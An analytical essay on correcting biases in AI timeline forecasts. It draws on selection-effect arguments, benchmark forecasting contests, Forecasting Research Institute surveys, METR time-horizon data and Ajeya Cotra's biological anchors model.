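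They propose that agencies state numerical probabilities on many well-defined questions and score them. A reader may take a word like "could" to mean 20% or 80%. Scoring many forecasts also lets agencies distinguish a bias from one unlucky forecast. If an analyst gives an event an 80% chance and it does not happen, nobody can tell from that alone whether she should have said 50%. If only 70% of her 80% forecasts come true over 400 independent questions, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error is 2 percentage points. The agency can then correct the bias it has measured and test whether its training and analytical methods improve accuracy.

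Because critics may not trust the agencies to grade themselves, Tetlock and Mellers also want rival camps to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. For example, people who think China's aims are defensive might agree to lower their confidence from 90% to 75% if its navy became more aggressive than they expected. Either camp could still explain away a bad result, but that would be more embarrassing after it had helped choose the test.

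When they wrote this, Tetlock and Mellers had no measurements of how much accuracy the agencies could gain. They called their curves "purely speculative" and warned that an agency publishing its scores might lose credibility if prediction markets did better. That same year, IARPA began tournaments that tested this kind of scoring on volunteers.

The remedy is harder to apply to estimates like the one on Iraq. Few countries have secret weapons programmes, and the truth may take years to emerge. An analyst's score on hundreds of questions about elections and border clashes would show whether she is generally overconfident, but perhaps not whether she overestimates what a hostile government is hiding. Tetlock and Mellers similarly say that analysts can learn from repeated feedback when they help direct drone attacks, but not when they forecast a succession in North Korea. Without such feedback,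 forecasters can reverse the direction of their revisions even when nobody is blaming them, and some AI timelines have moved later and then earlier again.

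## Discounting AI forecasters for who they are

Many readers adjust AI forecasts based on who made them rather than on a measured error. People who work on AI safety may have joined the field because they already expected powerful AI soon, and staff at AI companies may gain money or influence from saying that it is close. Both are reasons to suspect that their dates are too early. This correction is easy to apply because it doesn't require a record of past forecasts, but without that record it is hard to check.

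### Why AI forecasters may lean early

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, argues that optimists about AI progress are more likely to become AI researchers. It also argues that the most optimistic researchers are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If so, experts will expect AGI earlier than equally well-informed people chosen at random. In the group's data, AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who gave dates several decades earlier than people outside the field. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, because the groups may also differ in what they know. The group's *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

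In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere made a similar point about the published arguments on AI risk. He said that a small, intelligent community had spent years building the case that AGI would be dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into looking for arguments against it. People who find the case absurd usually work on something else rather than spend years rebutting it. A fair-minded newcomer will therefore find a more developed case for danger than against it, whether or not AGI is dangerous. Sempere's colleagues in the forecasting group Samotsvety compared this to Christian apologetics, since Christianity has far more full-time defenders than full-time critics. They conceded that early supporters of a correct but unpopular scientific theory would look the same. Sempere also admitted that he might have made it impossible for other people's arguments to change his mind.

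Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, considered the incentive for researchers to say that AI is 15 to 25 years away. Such a prediction makes a researcher's work sound relevant, and nobody can prove him wrong during his current career. Of 95 predictions made since 1950, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

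Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had probably misread a spreadsheet column about how each person reached a prediction as a record of who was an expert, and they agreed. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions and found that 54% of those by AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, but they fit the selection argument better than the original finding did.

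The incentive that Armstrong and Sotala describe does not justify moving every date later. It would lead someone who privately expects AI in 50 years to name an earlier date, and someone who expects it in five years to name a later one. They concluded that AI forecasts need much wider uncertainty.

### How large a discount selection can justify

Suppose that 2045 is the unbiased estimate for human-level AI. People who study the question arrive at estimates scattered around 2045 in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and only those who conclude "before 2040" join the field. The average estimate among those who join is

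m = μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (c − μ) / σ.

μ is the unbiased estimate, σ is the standard deviation and c is the cutoff for joining. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. With these numbers, z is −0.5 and φ(z)/Φ(z) is 1.14, so the members' average is 11.4 years too early, at about 2034. A reader who relies only on the members should add 11 years to their average.

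But the reader doesn't know that the unbiased estimate is 2045, since that is what she wants to find out. The table varies the unbiased estimate and keeps the same cutoff and standard deviation.

| Unbiased estimate | Share who join | Members' average | Years to add back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 69% | 2030 | 5 |
| 2040 | 50% | 2032 | 8 |
| 2045 | 31% | 2034 | 11 |
| 2050 | 16% | 2035 | 15 |
| 2060 | 2% | 2036 | 24 |

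The unbiased estimate varies by 25 years while the members' average varies by only six, so if she misjudges their average by one year, her correction can be off by five years or more. The standard deviation matters just as much. If it is 5 years instead of 10, she should add only about two years to a members' average of 2034. She would learn much more by also asking people who studied the question and did not join. In the original example they would say 2050 on average, and weighting the two groups by size gives 2045.

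All of this assumes people disagree only because of error. If the members joined because they had seen good evidence that others lacked, and that evidence points to 2034, then the right discount is zero and adding 11 years makes the forecast 11 years too late. Members may also have learned more since joining. If they now give equal weight to their original estimate and to new evidence pointing to 2045, their average is about 2039 and the right discount is about six years. The six-year discount is right only if the new evidence is a fair sample, which Sempere doubted.

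### Eli Lifland's discount and the benchmarks of 2022

Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used this kind of discount. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he recalls that in 2021 his median date for AGI was 2060, and that he generally assumed people in AI and AI safety were biased towards short timelines, or selected for them. He moved his median to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks. By January 2024 it was 2038, and he has revised it several times since.

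The benchmarks came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, set up in August 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would have on four tests by June 30, 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Result | Within the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
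| CIFAR-10, recognising images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the contest's forecasters did, and he considered whether they had done a poor job. The prizes came to about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained why the MMLU result fell outside his interval. But his MATH forecast had not reached the limit, and he thought the 50.3% result would very likely have surprised him anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the forecast's width. The score reached in 2022 was already at the 75th percentile of that forecast.

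The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%, came out on the day the question closed. If Google had released it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been scored as slightly too high, though the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the following months.

A reader who discounts insiders' forecasts assumes that outsiders are about right. Because Steinhardt had recruited general forecasters, the contest tested that assumption and not whether people in AI safety lean early. Moving an insider's date towards the outsiders' date improves it only if the outsiders are closer to the truth, and on MATH and MMLU the outsiders expected much less progress than there was.

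It is harder to say how much the discount itself hurt Lifland's forecast. He has not said how many years it added, and he had other reasons for a late date, such as possible shortages of training data. The evidence in 2022 was also mixed. When a reader suggested that AGI would probably also come sooner than expected, Lifland answered that an earlier review of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence of the opposite error. He was reluctant to let two benchmarks outweigh that review.

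After the miss, Steinhardt changed how he forecast. In July 2022 he published his own predictions of benchmark scores for June 2023, based on past trends and a list of specific improvements that could raise each score. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did about as well, while those on Hypermind again expected far too little progress on MMLU. Two questions are a small sample, but his method did not require him to decide whether AI researchers as a group were too excited.

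### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Forecasters who expect AGI soon have had at least one direct test. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast AI progress for the end of that year, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence") by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance of these machines leading to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The selection argument would discount these respondents' forecasts.

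| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
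| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

Their largest error in money terms was to underestimate revenue by almost half. This was partly because the survey's starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, was out of date. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, so a correct starting figure would have brought them to $19.2 billion at most, but revenue grew almost fivefold. They were also overconfident on this question, since only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the result.

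They erred in the direction a sceptic might expect on both SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and by a much larger factor on public concern. People who worry about AI expected many more Americans to soon share their worry, and the increase they predicted was several times the actual one.

A general discount for enthusiasm would have made these forecasts worse. If a reader had cut every predicted increase by a quarter, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified would have dropped from 88% to about 80%, very close to the result. The forecast of public concern would also have improved, but the other five would have been less accurate.

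Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The early group tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The late group was slightly more accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.059 against −0.014, but individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a gap this small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Giving the early group less weight would have improved accuracy by almost nothing.

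However, we can learn little from the comparison about people who think AGI is many decades away, because the survey reached few of them. One year of benchmark scores also isn't enough to determine when AGI will come. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI late if they think the benchmarks leave out most of what human workers do.

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

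Discounting a company's forecast raises a different problem, because the company may not believe its own forecast. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI whose intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research that November, Ryan Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

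Greenblatt first had to work out what Anthropic was predicting. In its blog post, the company said it expected powerful AI by then, but the document it submitted said such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed the company meant a chance of about 50%. A reader who discounts the stronger wording as salesmanship may only arrive at what the company said elsewhere.

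Greenblatt's 6% did not depend on Anthropic's motives. He asked what would have to happen during 2026 for the prediction to come true, assuming fairly smooth progress:

| Date | Speed-up of the company's research engineers | Engineering tasks AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day of human work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
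| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering | |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March row. The trend in METR's time horizons pointed to tasks of about 16 hours by the end of the year, and he thought AI would do worse on the messier work inside a company. He also expected the remaining gaps in AI's skills to take time to close, and calculated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. He thought the best counterargument was that AI had gone from barely managing such work to being fairly good at it in about 18 months, too short a period to trust the trend.

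Progress in 2026 was faster than that trend. Even Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours soon looked too low. How much AI speeds up engineers is harder to judge. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about fourfold in April, but in the middle of the year Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that coding had sped up about twofold. His estimate lies between Greenblatt's path and the one Anthropic's prediction implied. Greenblatt has since written that a real fourfold gain in productivity would radically shorten his timelines (his post is listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

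As of early December 2026, the prediction is unresolved. Greenblatt would call it clearly false if AI obviously can't automate AI research, other scientific work or most remote office jobs by the start of July 2027. Anthropic's timing has already become less definite. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. His shorter-range forecasts have also been too early. In 2025, for example, he expected AI to be writing 90% of code by that September, but Greenblatt found that it wasn't.

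Anthropic does have a financial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing for a share sale as a plan built on AI that improves AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Investors who think powerful AI is decades away would have less reason to buy shares. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That warning is unlikely to attract buyers, but companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

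An interest of this kind is a reason to give the company's statement less weight, but not a reason to move one's own forecast later. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, and then learns that Anthropic predicts it. If she believes the company would make this prediction 90% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false, her estimate should rise to 14%. If she believes the company is equally likely to make it either way, her estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if the company is less likely to predict powerful AI when it is coming than when it isn't, and a wish to attract investors gives no reason to think that.

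In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respects were repeating dates earlier than its own. It gave this only a little weight because many other researchers expected AI to take longer.

A reader with no estimate of her own might instead start from Anthropic's date and add the 11 years from the worked example, which gives 2038. Her date would be more accurate than Anthropic's only if powerful AI arrives after about 2032. In November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues, who do not work for an AI company, thought AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

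## Superforecasters and experts after underestimating AI progress

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists answered the same questions as superforecasters, outsiders whom a reader might trust over AI insiders. Some of the AI questions now have outcomes, which show that both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists did. The tournament's organiser has since started a regular survey of AI forecasts, which gives some evidence of whether forecasters have corrected for the error.

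### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

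According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes by mid-2025. Four concerned AI capabilities. Three of these were scores on tests for language models: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, before and after extremizing from 50% with a = 2, which squares the odds.

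| Outcome | Superforecasters | Extremized | Domain experts | Extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 1.0% | 21.4% | 6.9% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.6% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 6.0% | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.06% | 8.6% | 0.9% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Extremizing would have lowered 9.7% to 1.1%. Over the four outcomes, it would have worsened the superforecasters' Brier score from 0.82 to 0.96 and the experts' from 0.58 to 0.76. The superforecasters' log score would have worsened from 2.6 to 5.0.

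The superforecasters' forecasts were probably too low because most of them expected AI to improve slowly, not because each was cautious for lack of evidence, so extremizing would have magnified a shared mistake.

However, four events that all happened are not enough to tell whether extremizing would have made the tournament's forecasts worse overall. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and extremizing forecasts of 9.7% improves their average Brier score if fewer than about one in 18 of the events occur.

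### Climate technology and simple trends

A correction in the other direction would have improved the AI forecasts. Tripling the odds turns 9.7% into about 24%, close to the experts' average. But an analyst who concluded that forecasters underestimate new technology in general would have made the tournament's climate forecasts worse, because both groups had already predicted too much progress there in their median forecasts for 2024.

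| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI. It is also hard to say that specialists are the more reliable forecasters, because *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in Steinhardt's comparisons of benchmark forecasts, experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

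A correction limited to AI has better support, but all four outcomes depended on the same improvement in language models, so they provide little more evidence than a single error would.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

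The two rules did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly, so their success doesn't mean they handled AI well. A no-change rule would have missed the AI results altogether. Still, a forecaster who can't usually beat a trend line should have a good reason to forecast much less progress than the trend implies.

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. A weak link could still exist, because with 169 people a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, and 38 questions on a handful of subjects measure skill only roughly, which pulls any correlation towards zero. But nobody can use these scores to decide whose risk estimates deserve more weight, or to correct the estimates of less accurate participants.

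More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Extremizing with a = 2 would lower the superforecasters' forecast to 0.01%, even though they had just underestimated AI progress.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In the summer of 2025, the institute began a monthly survey of what experts and the public expect from AI, which it plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the survey, known as LEAP. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on the second round, covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, so fewer than half worked in computer science or industry.

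The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took both the institute's first and eighth surveys. The eighth, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, repeated a question from the first about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The forecaster Nate Silver devised this ten-point scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

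| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. The level that superforecasters most often ranked first rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

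Most individuals changed their answers little. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters compared, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9. For a group of about 58 superforecasters, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.12, so their average rise of 0.39 is unlikely to come from chance differences between individuals. It could still reflect AI news that they all read at around the same time.

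The institute also asked when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, and their median date is 2047.

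Experts' forecasts imply that the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, not 2050. They give an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes at all, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The 2057 figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

These dates also depend on a vote, because the question counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. A forecaster who expects other panelists to be slow to agree should therefore give a later date than her own estimate of when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute has already confused predictions of events with predictions of panelists' opinions. According to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*, it asked what share of panelists would choose each of several scenarios, but reported the answers as if they were probabilities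 of the scenarios. It revised the report after readers pointed this out.

These dates don't show whether the panelists have changed their timelines, because the institute had not asked them this question before. The superforecasters' date is three years earlier than the experts', whereas in 2022 superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. But the people and questions were different in 2022, and three years is a small gap between such uncertain dates.

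### Panel forecasts that AI overtook

The panel's short-term forecasts are a better test of whether forecasters corrected enough. In the fourth survey, run in November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In September 2025, the institute had published its scoring of the 2022 tournament, so anyone who followed its work could have known about the earlier underestimates.

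The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and links this to the errors of 2022. However, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

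The jump to 33% is weak evidence of how much the models improved. According to a note under the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems. The previous best models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because later problem sets can't reduce the best score below 33%.

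In the eighth survey, panelists forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, the median expert 3.4 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The superforecasters' median would be too low if the record rose by more than another 13% in the almost eight months left in the year.

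A forecast of 3.5 hours implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, the pace METR first reported for the years since 2019. The more recent pace, a doubling about every four months, would give about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. So the panel may well have extrapolated a trend, as the tournament results suggest forecasters should, but chosen the slower pace. When a trend has changed speed, advice to follow it is incomplete unless it specifies which pace to extrapolate.

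METR has since measured newer models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the November update by Kinniment and colleagues found that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably for a 50% success rate, which gives much longer horizons than 80% does. In the spring, one leading model had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, while the record at 80% was 1.5 hours. If the 80% horizon is still about an eighth of the 50% horizon, it is now about 5 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) discusses an extrapolation from another capability index, which gives 26.7 hours for September.

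Even 5 hours is well above the panel's forecast, but this ratio is too uncertain to use for correcting a forecast. Correcting the growth rate is safer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate would be biased if METR had hired more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

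Naam's main argument is a reason not to assume the same errors apply to AGI dates. He uses OpenAI and Google figures on internal research tasks and finds 80% horizons dozens of times shorter than benchmark extrapolations for the same models. The companies' own estimates come to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, compared with his September figure of 26.7 hours. His comparison depends on an extrapolated horizon, and he acknowledges objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, the panel's definition of AGI covers almost all non-physical work. If AI improves faster on tidy benchmark tasks than on that work, moving the AGI date by the size of the error in a benchmark forecast would overcorrect.

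Some of the panel's forecasts for 2026 also can't be scored yet, because forecasts that were too high can't be proven wrong until the year ends. Some events also look like surprises but don't meet the terms of the panel's questions. On June 12, two days after the ninth survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Panelists had just given a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. The order didn't qualify because Anthropic had already released both models.

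### New evidence and past errors

A forecaster who raises her forecast after a strong new model appears may be updating on new evidence without correcting a bias. Suppose she thinks the 80% horizon doubles every seven months. When METR reports 3.1 hours on May 8, she applies the same doubling time to the new figure and forecasts about 6.7 hours for the end of the year. If she also notices that her past forecasts repeatedly assumed too slow a pace, and switches to a doubling time of four months, she forecasts about 12 hours. The switch is a correction because her past errors are evidence about her method, not about the new model.

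An observer who saw only her final forecast couldn't tell these two changes apart. If the forecast were 9 hours, she might have updated and made half the correction, or she might have kept her method the same and heard about an unreleased model.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville updated his view of AI without correcting for a past error. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he said that they were now close. He cited their results in mathematics and in forecasting contests, including the success of a company he works with. He thinks his earlier statement was probably true when he made it.

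The rise in the panel's impact forecasts has the same problem. People who answered twice expected more from AI the second time, but their reasons could have been new models, news about investment, each other's forecasts or their own forecasting record. Superforecasters raised their forecasts more, which is consistent with those who had been most wrong in 2022 correcting most, but equally consistent with better models persuading sceptics. The comparison also does not follow individual participants from the 2022 tournament into the panel.

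The panel's forecasts can show more clearly whether the forecasters adjusted enough. If they did, some of their later forecasts should turn out too high and others too low. So far, the programming score and the time horizon both suggest the forecasts were too low, but the institute highlighted these two because AI had reached or approached the forecasts early. Once 2026 is over, the institute can score all the forecasts for the year, including those that turned out too high.

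If a forecaster who uses all her evidence expected to raise her forecast later, she would raise it now. So if superforecasters raise their impact forecasts in survey after survey, they are probably correcting too little each time. A single rise of 0.2 or 0.4 points doesn't suggest this.

The institute could isolate the effect of correction by showing the results of the 2022 tournament to a random half of the panelists just before they forecast, then comparing their answers with those of the other half. Both halves would have seen the same AI news, so any difference would come from the reminder of past errors. Once the outcomes were known, the institute could check whether the reminder had helped or had pushed people too far.

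### Risk forecasts under slow and rapid progress

In its two surveys after the timelines questions, the institute asked for many forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Asking this way separates a panelist's view of how fast AI will improve from her view of what would follow.

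The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, covered AI risks. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, shows the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years.

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

We can use these forecasts to calculate how correcting for underestimated progress would change a risk estimate. Suppose for simplicity that the two scenarios are the only ones, and that a reader who relied on the experts had given rapid progress a 20% chance. Her estimate of the risk for the century would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If she looks at the benchmark record and doubles the chance of rapid progress to 40%, her risk estimate rises to 5.2%, an increase of less than half.

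The reader would make the same kind of change to forecasts of AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth survey, from June and July 2026. The median expert expected life expectancy in the United States to reach 95 by 2100 under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress. Making the same increase in the chance of rapid progress would raise her average forecast from 87 to 89.

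Even if she became certain of rapid progress, her estimate of catastrophe would not rise above 10% on these numbers. To go higher, she would have to think the experts underestimate how dangerous such AI would be, and the results on mathematics and programming tests provide no evidence about that.

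## Ajeya Cotra's forecasts: cautious adjustments and repeated underestimates

Ajeya Cotra publishes her reasoning along with her numbers and errors, so readers can see why she revised a forecast, which a panel's median doesn't reveal. In 2020, while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, she produced one of the most influential AI timelines. She now works at METR and scores her own forecasts in public. She has underestimated AI progress more than once, in two cases after deliberately adjusting a number.

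### The biological anchors model

In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated when developers would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave a 10% chance that this would be possible by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Her model compares the computation that such an AI would need with the computation available to train it. For the first quantity, she used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", and weighted them by plausibility. One started from the computing capacity of a human brain, another from the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. For the second, she forecast how much companies would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would make that computation more useful. Together these give the growth of "effective compute". If transformative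 AI needs R times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

log R / log g.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's forecast growth rates with later data from Epoch AI. Her inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. She was close on spending and hardware prices. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was actually about 200%.

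Her main source for that input was a 2020 study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra suspected that this pace was too fast for transformative AI. Researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly and perhaps on several problems at once. She therefore assumed a slower rate of 30% a year, which halves the computation about every 32 months. She told readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and that some of them might prefer to adjust it the other way.

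Those readers would have been right. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the simple improvements, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was by then an easy task, unlike advancing the best AI systems. Cotra had corrected for a bias she suspected without any past errors from which to measure it, and her correction went in the wrong direction.

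### How the errors combined

Her caution explains only part of the miss, because her input would still have been far too low if she had kept the 68%. The table uses the formula above to show how long a trillionfold increase in effective compute takes as each error is removed. The formula is much simpler than Cotra's model, so only the differences between the rows matter.

| Growth assumptions | Growth per year | Years for a trillionfold increase |
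|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| Algorithmic progress at 68%, without her caution | 4.7 times | 18.0 |
| Algorithmic progress at 200% | 8.3 times | 13.1 |
| Spending, prices and length of training also corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

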